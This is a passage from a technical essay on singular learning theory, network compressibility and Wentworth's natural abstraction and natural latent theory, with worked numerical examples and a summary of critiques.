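A stricter tolerance leaves fewer acceptable weights. Singular learning theory, which the Japanese statistician Sumio Watanabe founded, describes how fast their number falls. Let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum. For small ε,

V(ε) ≈ c ε^λ (ln 1/ε)^(m−1),

where c is a constant, λ is the learning coefficient and m is a whole number called the multiplicity. Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, apply this formula to a small ball around one minimum, so that λ describes a particular trained network. Up to logarithmic corrections, singling out the good weights within the ball takes λ log₂(1/ε) bits. Halving the permitted error therefore costs about λ more bits.

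For a single weight w between −1 and 1 with excess loss w², the excess loss stays below ε when |w| < √ε. These weights fill a fraction √ε of the interval, so λ = ½. If the excess loss is w⁴, the condition is |w| < ε^¼, and λ = ¼. For ε = 0.0001, the weights that meet the condition fill 1 per cent of the interval in the first case and 10 per cent in the second. Locating them takes 6.6 bits for w² but only 3.3 bits for w⁴, because w⁴ is flatter near its minimum and the weight can be specified less precisely.

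In a regular model, every weight has its own effect on the predictions and the loss is quadratic near its minimum, so d weights give λ = d/2. Neural networks are not regular. Suppose a tiny network multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, and the right output is always zero. Its loss is proportional to w₁²w₂², which is zero whenever either weight is zero, so the good weights form a cross instead of a small disc. If the loss is exactly w₁²w₂² and ε = 0.0001, the good weights fill 5.6 per cent of the square from −1 to 1, and locating them takes 4.2 bits. With a regular loss of w₁² + w₂² and the same ε, it takes 13.6 bits. The cross has λ = ½ and m = 2, and the disc has λ = 1.

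A regular model has the same λ for all data, but a network's λ depends on the data and on which minimum training has found. *Almost Bayesian* (2025) notes that the coefficient of a whole region is the smallest of the local coefficients within it, because the most degenerate point contributes the most volume when ε is small. A point is degenerate if the weights can vary around it in many ways with little effect on the loss.

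The volume law also gives the average loss at each temperature. If V(ε) is proportional to ε^λ, the excess loss under the tempered posterior averages λ/β. For the loss w², this average is 1/(2β), which equals the error of a Gaussian component in reverse water-filling. At an error of λ/β, the description length λ ln(1/ε) changes by −β nats per unit of error, which matches the slope of Shannon's curve.

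### Watanabe's formula

Setting β = n and multiplying the minimum free energy by n gives the Bayesian free energy, F_n = −ln Z. Watanabe's formula, in the form given by *Recent Advances in Algebraic Geometry and Bayesian Statistics* (2022), is

F_n = nL_n(w₀) + λ ln n − (m−1) ln ln n + a random term that does not grow with n,

where L_n is the average loss on the n examples and w₀ is the best setting of the weights. The λ ln n term has a simple explanation. Examples can distinguish weights only if their average losses differ by more than about 1/n. The volume of weights within that tolerance is proportional to n^(−λ), and its negative logarithm is λ ln n. For a regular model, the term is (d/2) ln n, which statisticians have used since 1978 in the Bayesian information criterion to penalise models with many parameters. *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*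 (2026) derives a corresponding result for learners that choose actions to earn rewards.

The formula implies that the preferred solution can change suddenly as data accumulate. Suppose a simple solution has a loss of 0.10 and λ = 10, while a complex one has a loss of 0.09 and λ = 50. The complex solution saves 0.01 nats per example but takes 40 ln n more nats to specify, so it is preferred only after about 42,600 examples. Urdshals, Lau and colleagues point out in *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) that Bayesian learning has a mature theory of such phase transitions. Researchers have seen similar changes during gradient training, but the theory does not yet explain them.

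### Estimating the learning coefficient

Mathematicians have calculated λ exactly for only a few kinds of model. *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models* (2026) lists examples including mixture models, small neural networks and deep linear networks, and gives a procedure for calculating λ when the loss is a polynomial in two weights. For language models and similar networks, λ has to be estimated by sampling.

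Lau and colleagues use the relation between temperature and average loss. They start from trained weights w*, sample nearby weights from a tempered posterior and calculate

λ̂ = β (E[L_n(w)] − L_n(w*)), with β = n/ln n.

At this temperature, n times the average loss is nL_n(w₀) + λ ln n to leading order, which matches the free energy. Watanabe proved this in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion* (2012). The expansions in *On the overestimation of widely applicable Bayesian information criterion* (2019) show that the match does not extend to the ln ln n term. With a million examples and λ = 100, β is about 72,000 and the average rise in loss is 0.0014 nats.

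The sampler, stochastic gradient Langevin dynamics, resembles ordinary training. Each step follows the gradient on a small batch of examples, but also adds a pull back towards w* and random noise. If the noise hardly raises the loss, λ̂ is low.

Lau and colleagues checked the method on deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply by matrices and whose true λ is known. The estimates were accurate for networks with up to 100 million weights. They also trained the image classifier ResNet18 with different settings. Higher learning rates, smaller batches and more momentum (carrying over part of each update to the next) led to a lower λ̂ and higher test accuracy, even though the training loss fell to zero in most runs. ResNet18's true λ is unknown, so only comparisons between the runs are meaningful.

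The method can be unreliable. *Exact Algebraic Computation* stresses that the sampler is not guaranteed to converge. In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition* (2023), a badly chosen step size let the sampler move from the solution under study to one with a lower loss, which spoils the estimate. Smaller steps reduce this risk but take longer. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking & other phase transitions* (2025) likewise reports that the sampler needed tuning to be numerically stable.

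### The precision-complexity curve

The learning coefficient describes very small errors around one solution, while Vaintrob's post considers every level of error. His precision-complexity curve for a task gives, for each ε, the size of the smallest program that gets at most a fraction ε of the inputs wrong. He measures size by the number of logic gates in a circuit, because the minimum circuit size is computable, though hard to find. As Gietelink Oldenziel pointed out, this is a rate-distortion curve. Vereshchagin and Vitányi studied curves of this kind for individual objects, and the curves can have almost any shape.

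Vaintrob wanted to distinguish generalising from memorising more finely than a comparison of training and test scores allows. Someone learning French memorises the irregular verbs, but those verbs occur in both the training text and the test text, so comparing the scores doesn't reveal the memorisation. A programmer short of memory would notice it immediately, because one routine for regular verbs covers thousands of cases, while a routine for an irregular verb covers only one. Vaintrob calls these routines circuits and ranks them by efficiency, the accuracy gained per unit of complexity.

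His main example is a sorting task on ten-letter words from an alphabet of 100 symbols. The program has to recognise words that begin with certain strings, or exceptional prefixes. There is one exceptional prefix of length 1, 100 of length 2, 10,000 of length 3, and so on, so the prefixes of each length cover about 1 per cent of all words.

| Prefix length | Exceptional prefixes | Words still wrong after storing them | Accuracy gained per prefix |
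|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 9% | 10⁻² |
| 2 | 100 | 8% | 10⁻⁴ |
| 3 | 10,000 | 7% | 10⁻⁶ |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 6% | 10⁻⁸ |
| 10 | 10¹⁸ | 0% | 10⁻²⁰ |

The best program of a given size stores the shortest prefixes first. For sizes between the rows, it stores part of the next group. For example, storing 5,000 prefixes of length 3 brings the error to 7.5 per cent. Each further percentage point takes 100 times as many prefixes as the one before. If every stored prefix counts as one unit of complexity, minimising error plus size/β means storing only the prefixes that each reduce the error by more than 1/β. For β = 100,000, the program stores only the prefixes of lengths 1 and 2.

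With a finite training set, a circuit can always memorise a single example. If there are D examples, this raises training accuracy by 1/D for about one unit of complexity. In a training set of a million words, the gain is 10⁻⁶, the same per unit of complexity as for a prefix of length 3. Anything less efficient, such as a prefix of length 4, is not worth learning. The program can instead memorise the roughly 70,000 exceptional words still missing, and reach zero training error with about 80,000 entries instead of 10¹⁸. It would still be wrong on about 7 per cent of new words. The program therefore needs more data to learn the finer structure of the task, which gains less than 1/D of accuracy per unit of complexity.

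Vaintrob calls the example "incredibly dumb" and lists several ways real networks differ from it. Their computations do not divide neatly into separate circuits. The number of exceptions in real text seems to grow as a power law, not exponentially. The curve of a large language model would combine perhaps millions of behaviours, so no single one would stand out as a step.

A more basic problem is that training does not move along the rate-distortion curve. Gradient descent tends to find simple circuits before complex ones, even when the complex ones are more efficient. For example, a network learning arithmetic can memorize sums one at a time and gain a little from each, but the general rule doesn't help until most of its parts are in place.

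Parity is the extreme case. Suppose each input has 100 bits and the label is 1 if an odd number of bits in some hidden subset are 1. Naming the subset takes 100 bits, so a very short program solves the task perfectly. But a program with one wrong bit in its subset does no better than guessing, so the learner can't tell from its accuracy that it is close. Vaintrob notes that gradient-based training cannot learn parity in any reasonable time. When the labels have no errors, a computer can find the subset by solving a system of linear equations, so the obstacle is the training method. A low point on the precision-complexity curve therefore shows that a simple solution exists, but a network may not reach it.

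### Compressing networks that grok

In 2022, Alethea Power and colleagues reported that small networks sometimes fit all their training examples, fail on new ones for a long time, and then suddenly get those right too. They called this grokking. In *The Complexity Dynamics of Grokking* (2024), DeMoss, Sapora and colleagues tracked the description length of networks during grokking.

The tasks were addition, subtraction, multiplication and division modulo 113, where only the remainder after division by 113 counts. Each task has 113² = 12,769 equations. The networks were transformers, the type used in language models, with one or two layers, and trained on 20 or 30 per cent of the equations. A table of the answers to 20 per cent of the equations takes about 17,400 bits, while the rule for addition fits in a line of code. A network that replaces the table with the rule should therefore become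 easier to compress.

Compressing the raw weights doesn't show this, because they are full of random detail left over from their starting values and from training. DeMoss and colleagues used the algorithmic rate-distortion function of Vereshchagin and Vitányi to decide which detail to remove. The object is the trained network, the reproduction is a coarser network, and the distortion is the change in loss. They proceeded as follows:

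1. Approximate each weight matrix with a few dominant patterns, if that takes fewer numbers. A 128 by 128 matrix has 16,384 entries, while ten patterns take 2,570 numbers.
2. Round the resulting numbers to a grid.
3. Reject the coarser network if its loss differs from the original by ε or more.
4. Compress the accepted ones with bzip2, and search for the number of patterns and the grid spacing that give the smallest file.

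The files were 30 to 40 times smaller than those from bzip2 alone. Complexity rose while the networks memorised their training examples and fell as they began to generalise. Training these networks involved shrinking the weights (weight decay), adding noise to them, and penalising the number of patterns in each matrix. Networks trained without any of this regularisation also memorised the examples, but they remained complex and never generalised. For the finished networks, DeMoss and colleagues fitted curves in which the compressed size falls linearly as log ε increases. The volume law predicts the same shape for small errors.

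The experiment shows that complexity falls as networks generalise in these tasks, but it is weaker evidence that one causes the other. The noise and the penalty on patterns directly favour networks that round and compress well, so part of the fall is a direct result of the training method. The result also depends on the compressor. With rounding alone, complexity did not clearly rise and fall for addition and subtraction in networks trained with only weight decay.

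The main measurements used ε = 1, a generous tolerance. If the original network is almost always right, the coarse one may assign correct answers a typical probability of only 37 per cent. That is far better than guessing, which would assign them less than 1 per cent, but the file describes a noticeably worse network than the original.

DeMoss and colleagues also used the compressed sizes to calculate an upper bound on the error on new data. The bound adds the training error to a term that grows with √(K/2n), where K is the network's Kolmogorov complexity and n is the number of training examples. Every bound they calculated exceeded 100 per cent. With 20 per cent of the equations as training data, a network would have to compress to less than a kilobyte for the bound to be informative. The compressed sizes distinguish memorising networks from generalising ones, but they do not guarantee that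 a network generalises.

### Rounding the weights of language models

Urdshals and colleagues connected the learning coefficient with compression in a theorem. They constructed a two-part code in which the length of a model's name is the logarithm of the total volume of weights divided by the volume of weights that give nearly the same predictions. A model that occupies more of the weight space gets a shorter name. Compared with a code designed by someone who knows the true distribution, their code is longer by

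λ log n − (m−1) log log n + a term that stays bounded.

This extends minimum description length from regular models, which the older theory assumed, to neural networks. It requires independent data and a true distribution that the network can represent exactly.

A looser argument links λ to rounding. If we round d weights to a shared grid whose cells each have the same volume as the set of good weights, each weight needs about (λ/d) log₂(1/ε) bits. But a cell with that volume may not fit inside the set. In the earlier example with the loss w₁²w₂², the set is a cross, and a square with the same area includes points where the loss is 31 times the tolerance.

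To test the link, Urdshals and colleagues used Pythia language models with 14 million to 6.9 billion weights, saved at different stages of training. They rounded the weights to evenly spaced values and found the smallest number of values that kept the rise in loss below 0.5 nats. Models with a higher λ̂ needed more values, and a linear fit had an R² of at least 0.98 over a wide range of training.

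The fits behind that number leave out some of the saved models. By the argument about grids, the logarithm of the number of values should be linear in λ̂, but the fits use the number itself. λ̂ and the number of values also both rise during training, and plotting the number of values against training time gives similar curves, so the fits don't show that λ̂ predicts compressibility better than the training step does.

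Other compression methods gave less regular results. When Urdshals and colleagues removed minor patterns from the weight matrices, models with a higher λ̂ mostly tolerated less compression, but the trend levelled off late in training for the largest model. Adding noise in proportion to each weight produced the expected trend, but adding the same amount to every weight produced no clear trend. When they removed parts of the models at random and retrained them, the results were too irregular to compare with λ̂.

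The estimates are probably far from the true λ. They are in the hundreds, even for models with billions of weights. For a model with a billion weights and λ̂ = 300, the formula predicts less than a millionth of a bit per weight at the tolerance of 0.5, whereas rounding to a grid needs more than one bit. Urdshals and colleagues call their values unrealistic and say that estimates were unstable at the temperature that theory recommends. They used β = 30, at which an estimate of 100 corresponds, by the formula for λ̂, to an average rise in loss of 3.3 nats per token. The sampler was therefore exploring weights much worse than the trained ones. Because of these problems, Urdshals and colleagues compare estimates only within one model during training, assuming that the bias stays about the same.

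### Simple solutions that are not short

*Simple versus Short*, another LessWrong post, argues that a low λ means a network has found a short program only in special cases, though it is often taken to mean this in general. In a regular model, or one whose only degeneracy is that some weights have no effect, each weight that matters adds ½ to λ, so λ is half the number of weights in use. In more degenerate models, some weights that matter add less than ½.

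The post's example is a computer that reads a program from a tape and may misread each symbol with a small probability. These probabilities are the parameters of the model, and the correct program corresponds to zero errors. Suppose the computer misreads one bit with probability w. If a single misreading makes the output wrong, the probability of a wrong output is proportional to w. The loss in this model grows as the square of that probability, so it is proportional to w², and the bit adds ½ to λ.

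Now suppose the program runs three times and takes a majority vote, so it fails only if the computer misreads the bit at least twice. The probability of failure is 3w² − 2w³, or 0.0003 for w = 0.01. The loss is then proportional to w⁴, and the bit adds only ¼. A bit protected against k misreadings adds at most 1/(2k+2).

If the contributions of separate bits add up, a program with 100 unprotected bits has λ = 50, and one with 150 bits, each protected against one misreading, has λ = 37.5. The second program is 50% longer and takes longer to run, but it occupies more volume, so Bayesian learning gives it a higher posterior probability when the losses are equal and there is enough data. Short solutions can also have a high λ. A regular model with 1,000 weights that must all equal 0.5 can be described in a few words, but it has λ = 500 because a small change to any weight increases the loss.

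This difference remains under the theorem of Urdshals and colleagues. Their code assigns a degenerate solution a short codeword because the sender and receiver already share the network's architecture, and the codeword's length measures volume in the network's weight space. Kolmogorov complexity counts the symbols in a program, regardless of whether the program would still work with errors in it.

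It is not known whether gradient training also favours error correction. *Simple versus Short* suggests looking at backup heads, transformer components that take over when a researcher disables another component doing the same job. A network with backup heads has more components than the task needs, but damage to any one part has less effect on the loss.

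## Natural abstractions and natural latents, from 2019

Anyone who uses the information bottleneck has to choose a target. John Wentworth, an AI safety researcher, has argued since 2019 that the physical world largely determines this choice. Most of what a mind might want to predict is some distance away, in space or time, from what it is observing, and most details of what it observes have no predictable effect at that distance. The useful summary of an object would then be the information it contains about distant things, and minds with different purposes would form much the same summary. In this section, complexity means the number of bits a summary keeps about one part of a system, and accuracy means the number of bits it provides about other parts.

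### Three claims

Wentworth set out the natural abstraction hypothesis in *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, a LessWrong post of 2021. It combines three claims:

1. Distant parts of the world depend on a system only through a summary much smaller than the system itself.
2. Many kinds of mind, including artificial ones, learn to use approximately the same summaries.
3. These summaries are mostly the concepts people use in everyday thought and language.

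A metal gear contains an enormous number of vibrating atoms, but a gear at the other end of the gearbox responds only to the first gear's angle of rotation, a single number. The claims can fail separately. Small summaries of the world might exist even if different minds form different concepts, or machines might agree with one another on concepts that people lack.

The second claim also requires the summaries to be distinct. A mind could track a gear's speed and temperature, or some product of powers of the two, and there are infinitely many such products. Wentworth thinks the natural choices are roughly discrete, with none arbitrarily close to another. His main evidence is that a person can learn a new word from a few examples, which would be impossible if every arrangement of atoms were a candidate meaning. He does not expect every mind to have every concept. Islanders near the equator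 may have no concept of snow, but any two people who have a concept of snow should have the same one.

Commenters on the post were doubtful. One pointed out that traditional Polynesian navigators steer by imagining a third island and tracking its position against the stars, and that Western anthropologists struggled to understand this. Another example was land ownership, which in American law extended upwards without limit until aeroplanes made that impractical. In both cases the concept depends on the task and the available tools as well as the thing described. This is a problem for the third claim in particular, and more so for concepts like justice than for concepts like trees.

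### The telephone theorem

In the game of Telephone, players whisper a message along a line until it comes out garbled. Wentworth's *The Telephone Theorem* (2021) treats the physical world in the same way. Let M₀ be the original message and M₁, M₂, … its later versions, each depending only on the one before. By the data-processing inequality,

I(M₀;M₁) ≥ I(M₀;M₂) ≥ … ≥ 0.

The amount of information falls along the chain but cannot go below zero, so if it starts finite, it approaches a limit and the late steps lose almost none of it. Over a long enough chain, information disappears unless the later steps preserve it almost perfectly. If each player mishears a fair coin toss one time in ten, 0.53 bits about the toss remain after one step, 0.08 after five and 0.008 after ten.

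The second half of the theorem describes what perfect preservation requires. Leon Lang gives an exact statement for finite variables in *Making the Telephone Theorem and Its Proof Precise*. For a chain M₀ → M₁ → M₂, the information about M₀ is the same in M₁ as in M₂ if and only if

P(M₀|m₁) = P(M₀|m₂)

for every pair of values m₁ and m₂ that can occur together. If no information is lost, M₁ adds nothing about M₀ for someone who knows M₂, so both must lead to the same prediction. Some function of M₁ therefore always equals some function of M₂, and Wentworth calls this equality a deterministic constraint. The prediction P(M₀|m₁) is the minimal sufficient statistic of M₁ for M₀.

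The messages can be layers of air around a toaster, if each layer separates everything inside it from everything outside. They can also be the states of a box of gas at successive moments. Collisions between molecules amplify tiny uncertainties until almost all detail about the starting positions is useless, but the energy, the number of molecules and the volume, which are the variables physicists use to describe a gas, stay constant.

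The constraint only has to become exact in the limit. Suppose someone cuts two new pieces of string to the length of an original, throws the original away, does the same with each new piece, and so on. Every cut has an independent error with a standard deviation of 1 cm, so no string exactly matches the one it was copied from. But the average length changes less each round as the number of strings grows. The errors added to the average have variances of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, which sum to 1, so some information about the original length is never lost. If the original length had a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 10 cm, about 3.3 bits remain. With only one new string per step, the variance would grow by 1 each time, and 0.07 bits would remain after 1,000 steps.

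A reader objected that the mathematics is close to a tautology, because the conditional distribution always contains everything useful for prediction and a quantity bounded below cannot fall forever. The objection is partly right. The proof is short, and it does not show that the surviving summary is small. For example, a chain of perfect photocopiers would preserve a whole book. The first claim of the hypothesis also depends on a fact about our universe, that noise and chaos destroy nearly everything else.

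### Sufficient summaries without identical draws

Wentworth also wanted to know what form these summaries take. The original Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem covers independent draws from a single distribution. His generalised version of 2021 allows variables with different distributions, at the price of some exceptions. Suppose that X₁, …, Xₙ are independent given a parameter θ, and that a smooth summary with D components is sufficient for θ. Then all but at most D of the variables follow the exponential form:

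P(x|θ) = (1/Z(θ)) exp[f(θ)·Σ gᵢ(xᵢ)] · Π P(xᵢ|θ₀) · Π P(xⱼ|θ).

The sum and the first product run over the ordinary variables i, and the last product runs over the exceptions j. The functions f and gᵢ have at most D components, and θ₀ is any fixed reference value.

The proof takes logarithms, which turn the evidence about θ into a sum with one term for each variable. Since the summary has D components, changes in the data can move this sum in at most D independent directions. The proof then chooses D variables that together account for all those directions and holds their values fixed. This fixes the directions too, so every other variable can only contribute a combination of the same D functions of θ, which is the exponential form. The chosen variables can have any distribution.

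For example, a laboratory might measure a physical constant with 1,000 instruments of different precision whose errors are normal, and three whose errors follow a Cauchy distribution. The Cauchy instruments are the exceptions, and their three readings, together with a weighted sum of the normal readings, form a sufficient summary with four components.

The theorem also extends to variables that influence one another, if each interacts directly with only a few others. The exceptions then occur in groups of neighbouring variables. In a computer circuit built from two-input gates, where each gate's output feeds at most two other gates, there are fewer than 36 exceptions for each component of the summary. With a million gates and a ten-component summary, at least 99.96 per cent of the variables would follow the exponential form.

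Wentworth hoped to prove from this that the parts of a system follow exponential families given the natural abstraction, which would make abstractions much easier to compute. The proof was wrong, and by 2023 he thought the statement itself was 80 per cent likely to be false. The generalised theorem is still correct, but its relevance to natural abstractions is uncertain.

### Natural latents

The later version of the theory needs no long chain. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, consider two agents, Alice and Bob, who make the same predictions about two observable variables, X₁ and X₂. They may explain those predictions with different latent variables, meaning variables that they do not observe directly. A latent Λ is natural if it meets two conditions:

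- Mediation: X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, so that I(X₁;X₂|Λ) = 0.
- Redundancy: each of X₁ and X₂ alone determines Λ, so that H(Λ|X₁) = H(Λ|X₂) = 0.

A die's bias mediates between two rolls, because someone who knows the bias learns nothing about one roll from the other. A bicycle's colour is redundant across small patches of its photograph, because any one patch reveals the colour.

Their main theorem is that any mediator Λ determines any redundant variable Λ′. With two observables, redundancy means that Λ′ = f₁(X₁) = f₂(X₂) for some functions f₁ and f₂. Because Λ is a mediator, X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ, and so are f₁(X₁) and f₂(X₂). Both functions equal Λ′, so Λ′ is independent of itself given Λ, which means it is constant once Λ is fixed.

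The theorem tolerates small errors. If the mediation error I(X₁;X₂|Λ) is at most ε_med, and each part determines Λ′ to within ε_red bits, then

H(Λ′|Λ) ≤ ε_med + 2ε_red.

This holds because H(Λ′|Λ) is the sum of the information that X₁ adds about Λ′ and the uncertainty that remains after seeing X₁. The remaining uncertainty is at most ε_red. The information that X₁ adds is at most ε_med + ε_red, because X₂ nearly determines Λ′ and shares at most ε_med bits with X₁ given Λ.

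A natural latent is redundant, so every mediator determines it, which makes it the smallest mediator. It is also the largest redundant variable because, as a mediator, it determines all the others. Two natural latents for the same pair of observables therefore determine each other, so they differ only in how their values are labeled, like temperatures in Celsius and Fahrenheit.

If Alice's latent is natural, it is a function of any mediator Bob might use, so she can be certain that his model contains her concept. No other latent gives her this guarantee. Bob could use either X₁ or X₂ as his latent, since X₁ and X₂ are trivially independent given either one. Alice's latent must therefore be a function of each of them, which is the redundancy condition. The guarantee assumes that Bob's latent explains the whole dependence between X₁ and X₂, and that both agents divide the world into the same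 observables. Wentworth and Lorell add that the agents would still have to find out which of their words refer to which latents.

#### Temperature

Wentworth and Lorell's standard example is a gas at equilibrium, though they give no calculation for it. Suppose a large container of helium is at room temperature and pressure, and its temperature could be anywhere within a 10-degree range. Let X₁ and X₂ be the states of the atoms in two separate cubes, each a tenth of a millimetre across. Each cube holds about 2.5 × 10¹³ atoms, whose speeds determine the temperature to within about 0.00005 degrees, so the two cubes share about 15 bits of information. Chaotic collisions scramble the other information about the atoms, so the cubes are nearly independent given the temperature.

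The exact temperature is a perfect mediator here, but it is not redundant, because it has infinitely many digits and neither cube determines them all, so it has to be rounded. Mediation fails if the rounding is coarse, because both cubes still carry information about the next few digits, and redundancy fails if it is fine, because the cubes give different values for the last digit. Rounding to steps of 0.0002 degrees gives a mediation error of about 0.3 bits and a redundancy error of about 0.7 bits, both small compared with 15 bits. Larger cubes would have more bits in common, but similar errors would remain.

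#### Two batches of coin tosses

In an example with exact probabilities, Wentworth and Lorell take a coin whose bias has a uniform prior and toss it in two batches of 1,000. The bias mediates exactly between the batches. As the redundant variable they use the median of the first batch, which shows whether the majority of its tosses were heads or tails. The first batch determines this majority, and the second batch nearly always has the same one. Someone who has seen only the second batch has an average uncertainty of 0.058 bits about the majority in the first. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from coins with a bias within a few hundredths of ½.

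The theorem bounds the uncertainty that remains about the winner, once the bias is known, at 2 × 0.058 ≈ 0.12 bits. One of the two redundancy errors is zero, so 0.058 bits is also a valid bound. The actual uncertainty is about 0.04 bits.

But the winner is not a natural latent, because it does not mediate between the two batches. The batches share about 3.9 bits of information, and 2.9 of these remain once one knows who won the first batch. The example therefore tests the theorem with a mediator and a redundant variable that are quite different.

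### A bottleneck curve with a corner

Rate-distortion theory can describe a natural latent Λ exactly, as the minimal sufficient statistic of X₁ for predicting X₂. Λ is sufficient because it is a function of X₁ and X₁ and X₂ are independent given Λ. It is minimal because every other sufficient statistic of X₁ is also a mediator and therefore determines Λ. By the same argument, Λ is also the minimal sufficient statistic of X₂ for predicting X₁.

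Most pairs of variables have no single summary that works in both directions. For the two batches of tosses, the minimal sufficient statistics are the number of heads in the first batch and the number in the second, which usually differ. Each count takes 9.97 bits, of which only 3.9 are about the other batch.

With an exact natural latent no bits are wasted. Let X₁ be the input of an information bottleneck and X₂ the target. The summary Λ costs H(Λ) bits, and since X₂ determines Λ, all of those bits are about the target:

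I(X₁;Λ) = I(Λ;X₂) = I(X₁;X₂) = H(Λ).

The bottleneck curve therefore rises with a slope of 1 up to H(Λ) and then stays flat, which is the shape Kolchinsky and colleagues found for labels that are a function of the input. For finite variables the converse also holds, so any pair whose curve has this shape has an exact natural latent. Any β above 1 selects Λ, up to relabelling, so two learners who weight accuracy very differently would still keep the same information if both reach the optimum.

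### Common information

Information theorists had studied similar quantities in the 1970s, although Wentworth and Lorell do not discuss them. In 1973, Péter Gács and János Körner defined the common information of X₁ and X₂ as the entropy of the largest variable that each determines alone. This is the number of bits per item that two people can agree on without communicating if one sees only X₁ and the other only X₂. In 1975, Aaron Wyner proposed a different measure, the smallest value of I(X₁,X₂;W) over all mediators W. This is the fewest bits per item that two separate machines must share to generate X₁ and X₂ with the right joint distribution.

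In the terms used here, Gács and Körner measure the largest redundant variable and Wyner measures the cheapest mediator. Mutual information always lies between them:

Gács–Körner ≤ I(X₁;X₂) ≤ Wyner.

| Pair of variables | Gács–Körner | Mutual information | Wyner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten coin tosses and an exact copy | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| One toss and a report that is wrong one time in ten | 0 | 0.53 | 0.87 |
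| Both of these pairs together | 10 | 10.53 | 10.87 |

In the second row, every combination of toss and report can occur, so a function of one can always match a function of the other only if both functions are constant. The mediator that carries the least information is a hidden toss that the two variables each copy with a 5.3 per cent error rate.

For finite variables, the three quantities coincide exactly when a natural latent exists. If V is the largest redundant variable, then

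I(X₁;X₂) = H(V) + I(X₁;X₂|V),

so the Gács–Körner value equals the mutual information only if V is also a mediator. In that case V is a natural latent, and it achieves Wyner's minimum too, because no mediator can have fewer than I(X₁;X₂) bits of information about the pair.

The Gács–Körner value counts only exact agreement. If the copy in the first row got each toss wrong one time in a million, that value would fall from 10 bits to zero, while the mutual information would fall by only 0.0002 bits. Wentworth and Lorell's approximate conditions are more useful here because under them the ten tosses remain a natural latent, with a redundancy error of 0.0002 bits.

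### Limited bandwidth

The theorems concern translation between agents that already have models. Wentworth and Lorell argue only informally that minds will tend to form natural latents. A system that predicts some observables from others through a limited-bandwidth channel should tend to represent the smallest mediator. A system that must not depend too heavily on any single input should tend to track the largest redundant variable. When a natural latent exists, the smallest mediator and the largest redundant variable are the same.

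Part of the bandwidth argument is provable. Suppose a predictor receives X₁, encodes it as a message T, and predicts X₂ from T alone. If T keeps all the information X₁ has about X₂, then T is a mediator and so determines Λ. If the channel can also carry only H(Λ) bits, T can contain no other information, so it must be Λ with different labels.

The argument fails if the channel is narrower, because one predictor might keep the first half of Λ and another the second half with equal accuracy. If the channel is wider, T determines Λ but may also contain any amount of irrelevant detail. The theorem also does not show that training produces a predictor that is near the optimum or has a narrow channel. Invertible networks have no such channel before their final step.

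### The critique of 2023

Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner reviewed Wentworth's programme in 2023. They wrote out full proofs of the telephone theorem and the generalised Koopman–Pitman–Darmois theorem, which he had only sketched. He replied to their criticisms in the comments, and the 2025 paper answers some of them.

One concerned the choice of variables. Suppose that two particles on a line are either both to the left of some point or both to the right of it. Each particle's position reveals the side, so the side is redundant information. A physicist can also describe the system by its centre of mass and the distance between the particles. The distance does not reveal the side, so nothing is redundant in this description. Wentworth answered that physical influences are local, which gives a strongly preferred way to divide up the world, and that nobody would use variables that mix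 five distant patches of space. How one describes the inside of each patch makes no difference to the theory. Chan, Lang and Jenner were not convinced, because a centre of mass also combines distant particles and is an ordinary variable in physics. The 2025 paper assumes that the agents agree on the observables, so it doesn't resolve this disagreement.

They also complained that the theorems applied to infinite limits. A gear's rotation matters to someone a few feet away, but from another galaxy it is as irrelevant as the motion of a single atom, so a theorem about infinite distance would discard it. Wentworth fully agreed, and said he had been working on finite approximations. The error bounds of 2025 are an improvement, since exact natural latents seldom exist outside constructed examples. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that many distributions have no good approximate natural latent either.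 Their bounds also get worse as the number of observables grows, so for 1,000 rolls of a die they recommend treating the first 500 and the last 500 as two observables rather than treating each roll as one.

A third criticism, which Wentworth fully accepted, was that mutual information does not account for how a mind encodes what it knows. Some cryptographic functions are easy to compute but practically impossible to reverse. A concept scrambled by such a function would keep all its information, but nobody could use it. Two minds might therefore hold equivalent natural latents and still be unable to understand each other. The guarantee for Alice and Bob has the same weakness, because it establishes that a translation exists without limiting how long it would take to compute.

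Wentworth wrote that the theory had basically proved that summaries at large distances are small. Chan, Lang and Jenner replied that the theorems do not cover this point. Wentworth conceded that he had been overexcited and had used intuitions from physics to infer small summaries from deterministic constraints.

Finally, they thought the work was too far from real neural networks. Wentworth had announced a plan for experiments in 2021, but two years later there had been no major test, while other researchers were making progress by examining networks directly. Wentworth replied that he had run some simple checks on networks trained on handwritten digits, and that he was trying to find the right concepts quickly rather than build a defensible case. He also thought it was a mistake to formalise ideas before knowing which formalism was right. That may be a sensible way to do early research,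 but the theorems therefore give the hypothesis little support, and it has to rely on other evidence.

### Condensation

Sam Eisenstat has proposed a related theory of concepts called condensation. In an online review, *Condensation*, Abram Demski contrasts it with ordinary compression. The shortest encoding of a data set can be unintelligible and unusable until one decodes all of it. Eisenstat's theory instead counts the bits needed to answer particular questions about the data.

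Demski imagines an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each tagged with the questions it helps to answer. Visitors may ask several questions at once, and the clerk must fetch every notebook with a matching tag. In this theory, complexity is measured only by the amount of text fetched, so storage and the clerk's thinking don't count.

Suppose there are two questions. Answering both requires 10 bits of shared background, and each also needs 5 bits of its own.

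| Arrangement | First question | Second question | Both questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| One notebook with everything | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| A separate notebook for each question | 15 | 15 | 30 |
| A shared notebook and one for each question | 15 | 15 | 20 |

The last arrangement is the best in every column. By Shannon's theory, no code can use fewer bits on average than the entropy of the answers. Eisenstat calls a condensation perfect if it reaches this limit for every set of questions. When he counts the bits, he assumes that notebooks with more tags help to decode those with fewer, as a book on differential equations might help someone read one on fluid mechanics.

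For two questions, a perfect condensation exists exactly when the two answers have a natural latent. If each question can be answered by reading as little as possible, the shared notebook contains only information that either answer alone determines, which is the redundancy condition. If both can be answered together by reading as little as possible, the two separate notebooks have no information in common beyond what is in the shared one, which is the mediation condition.

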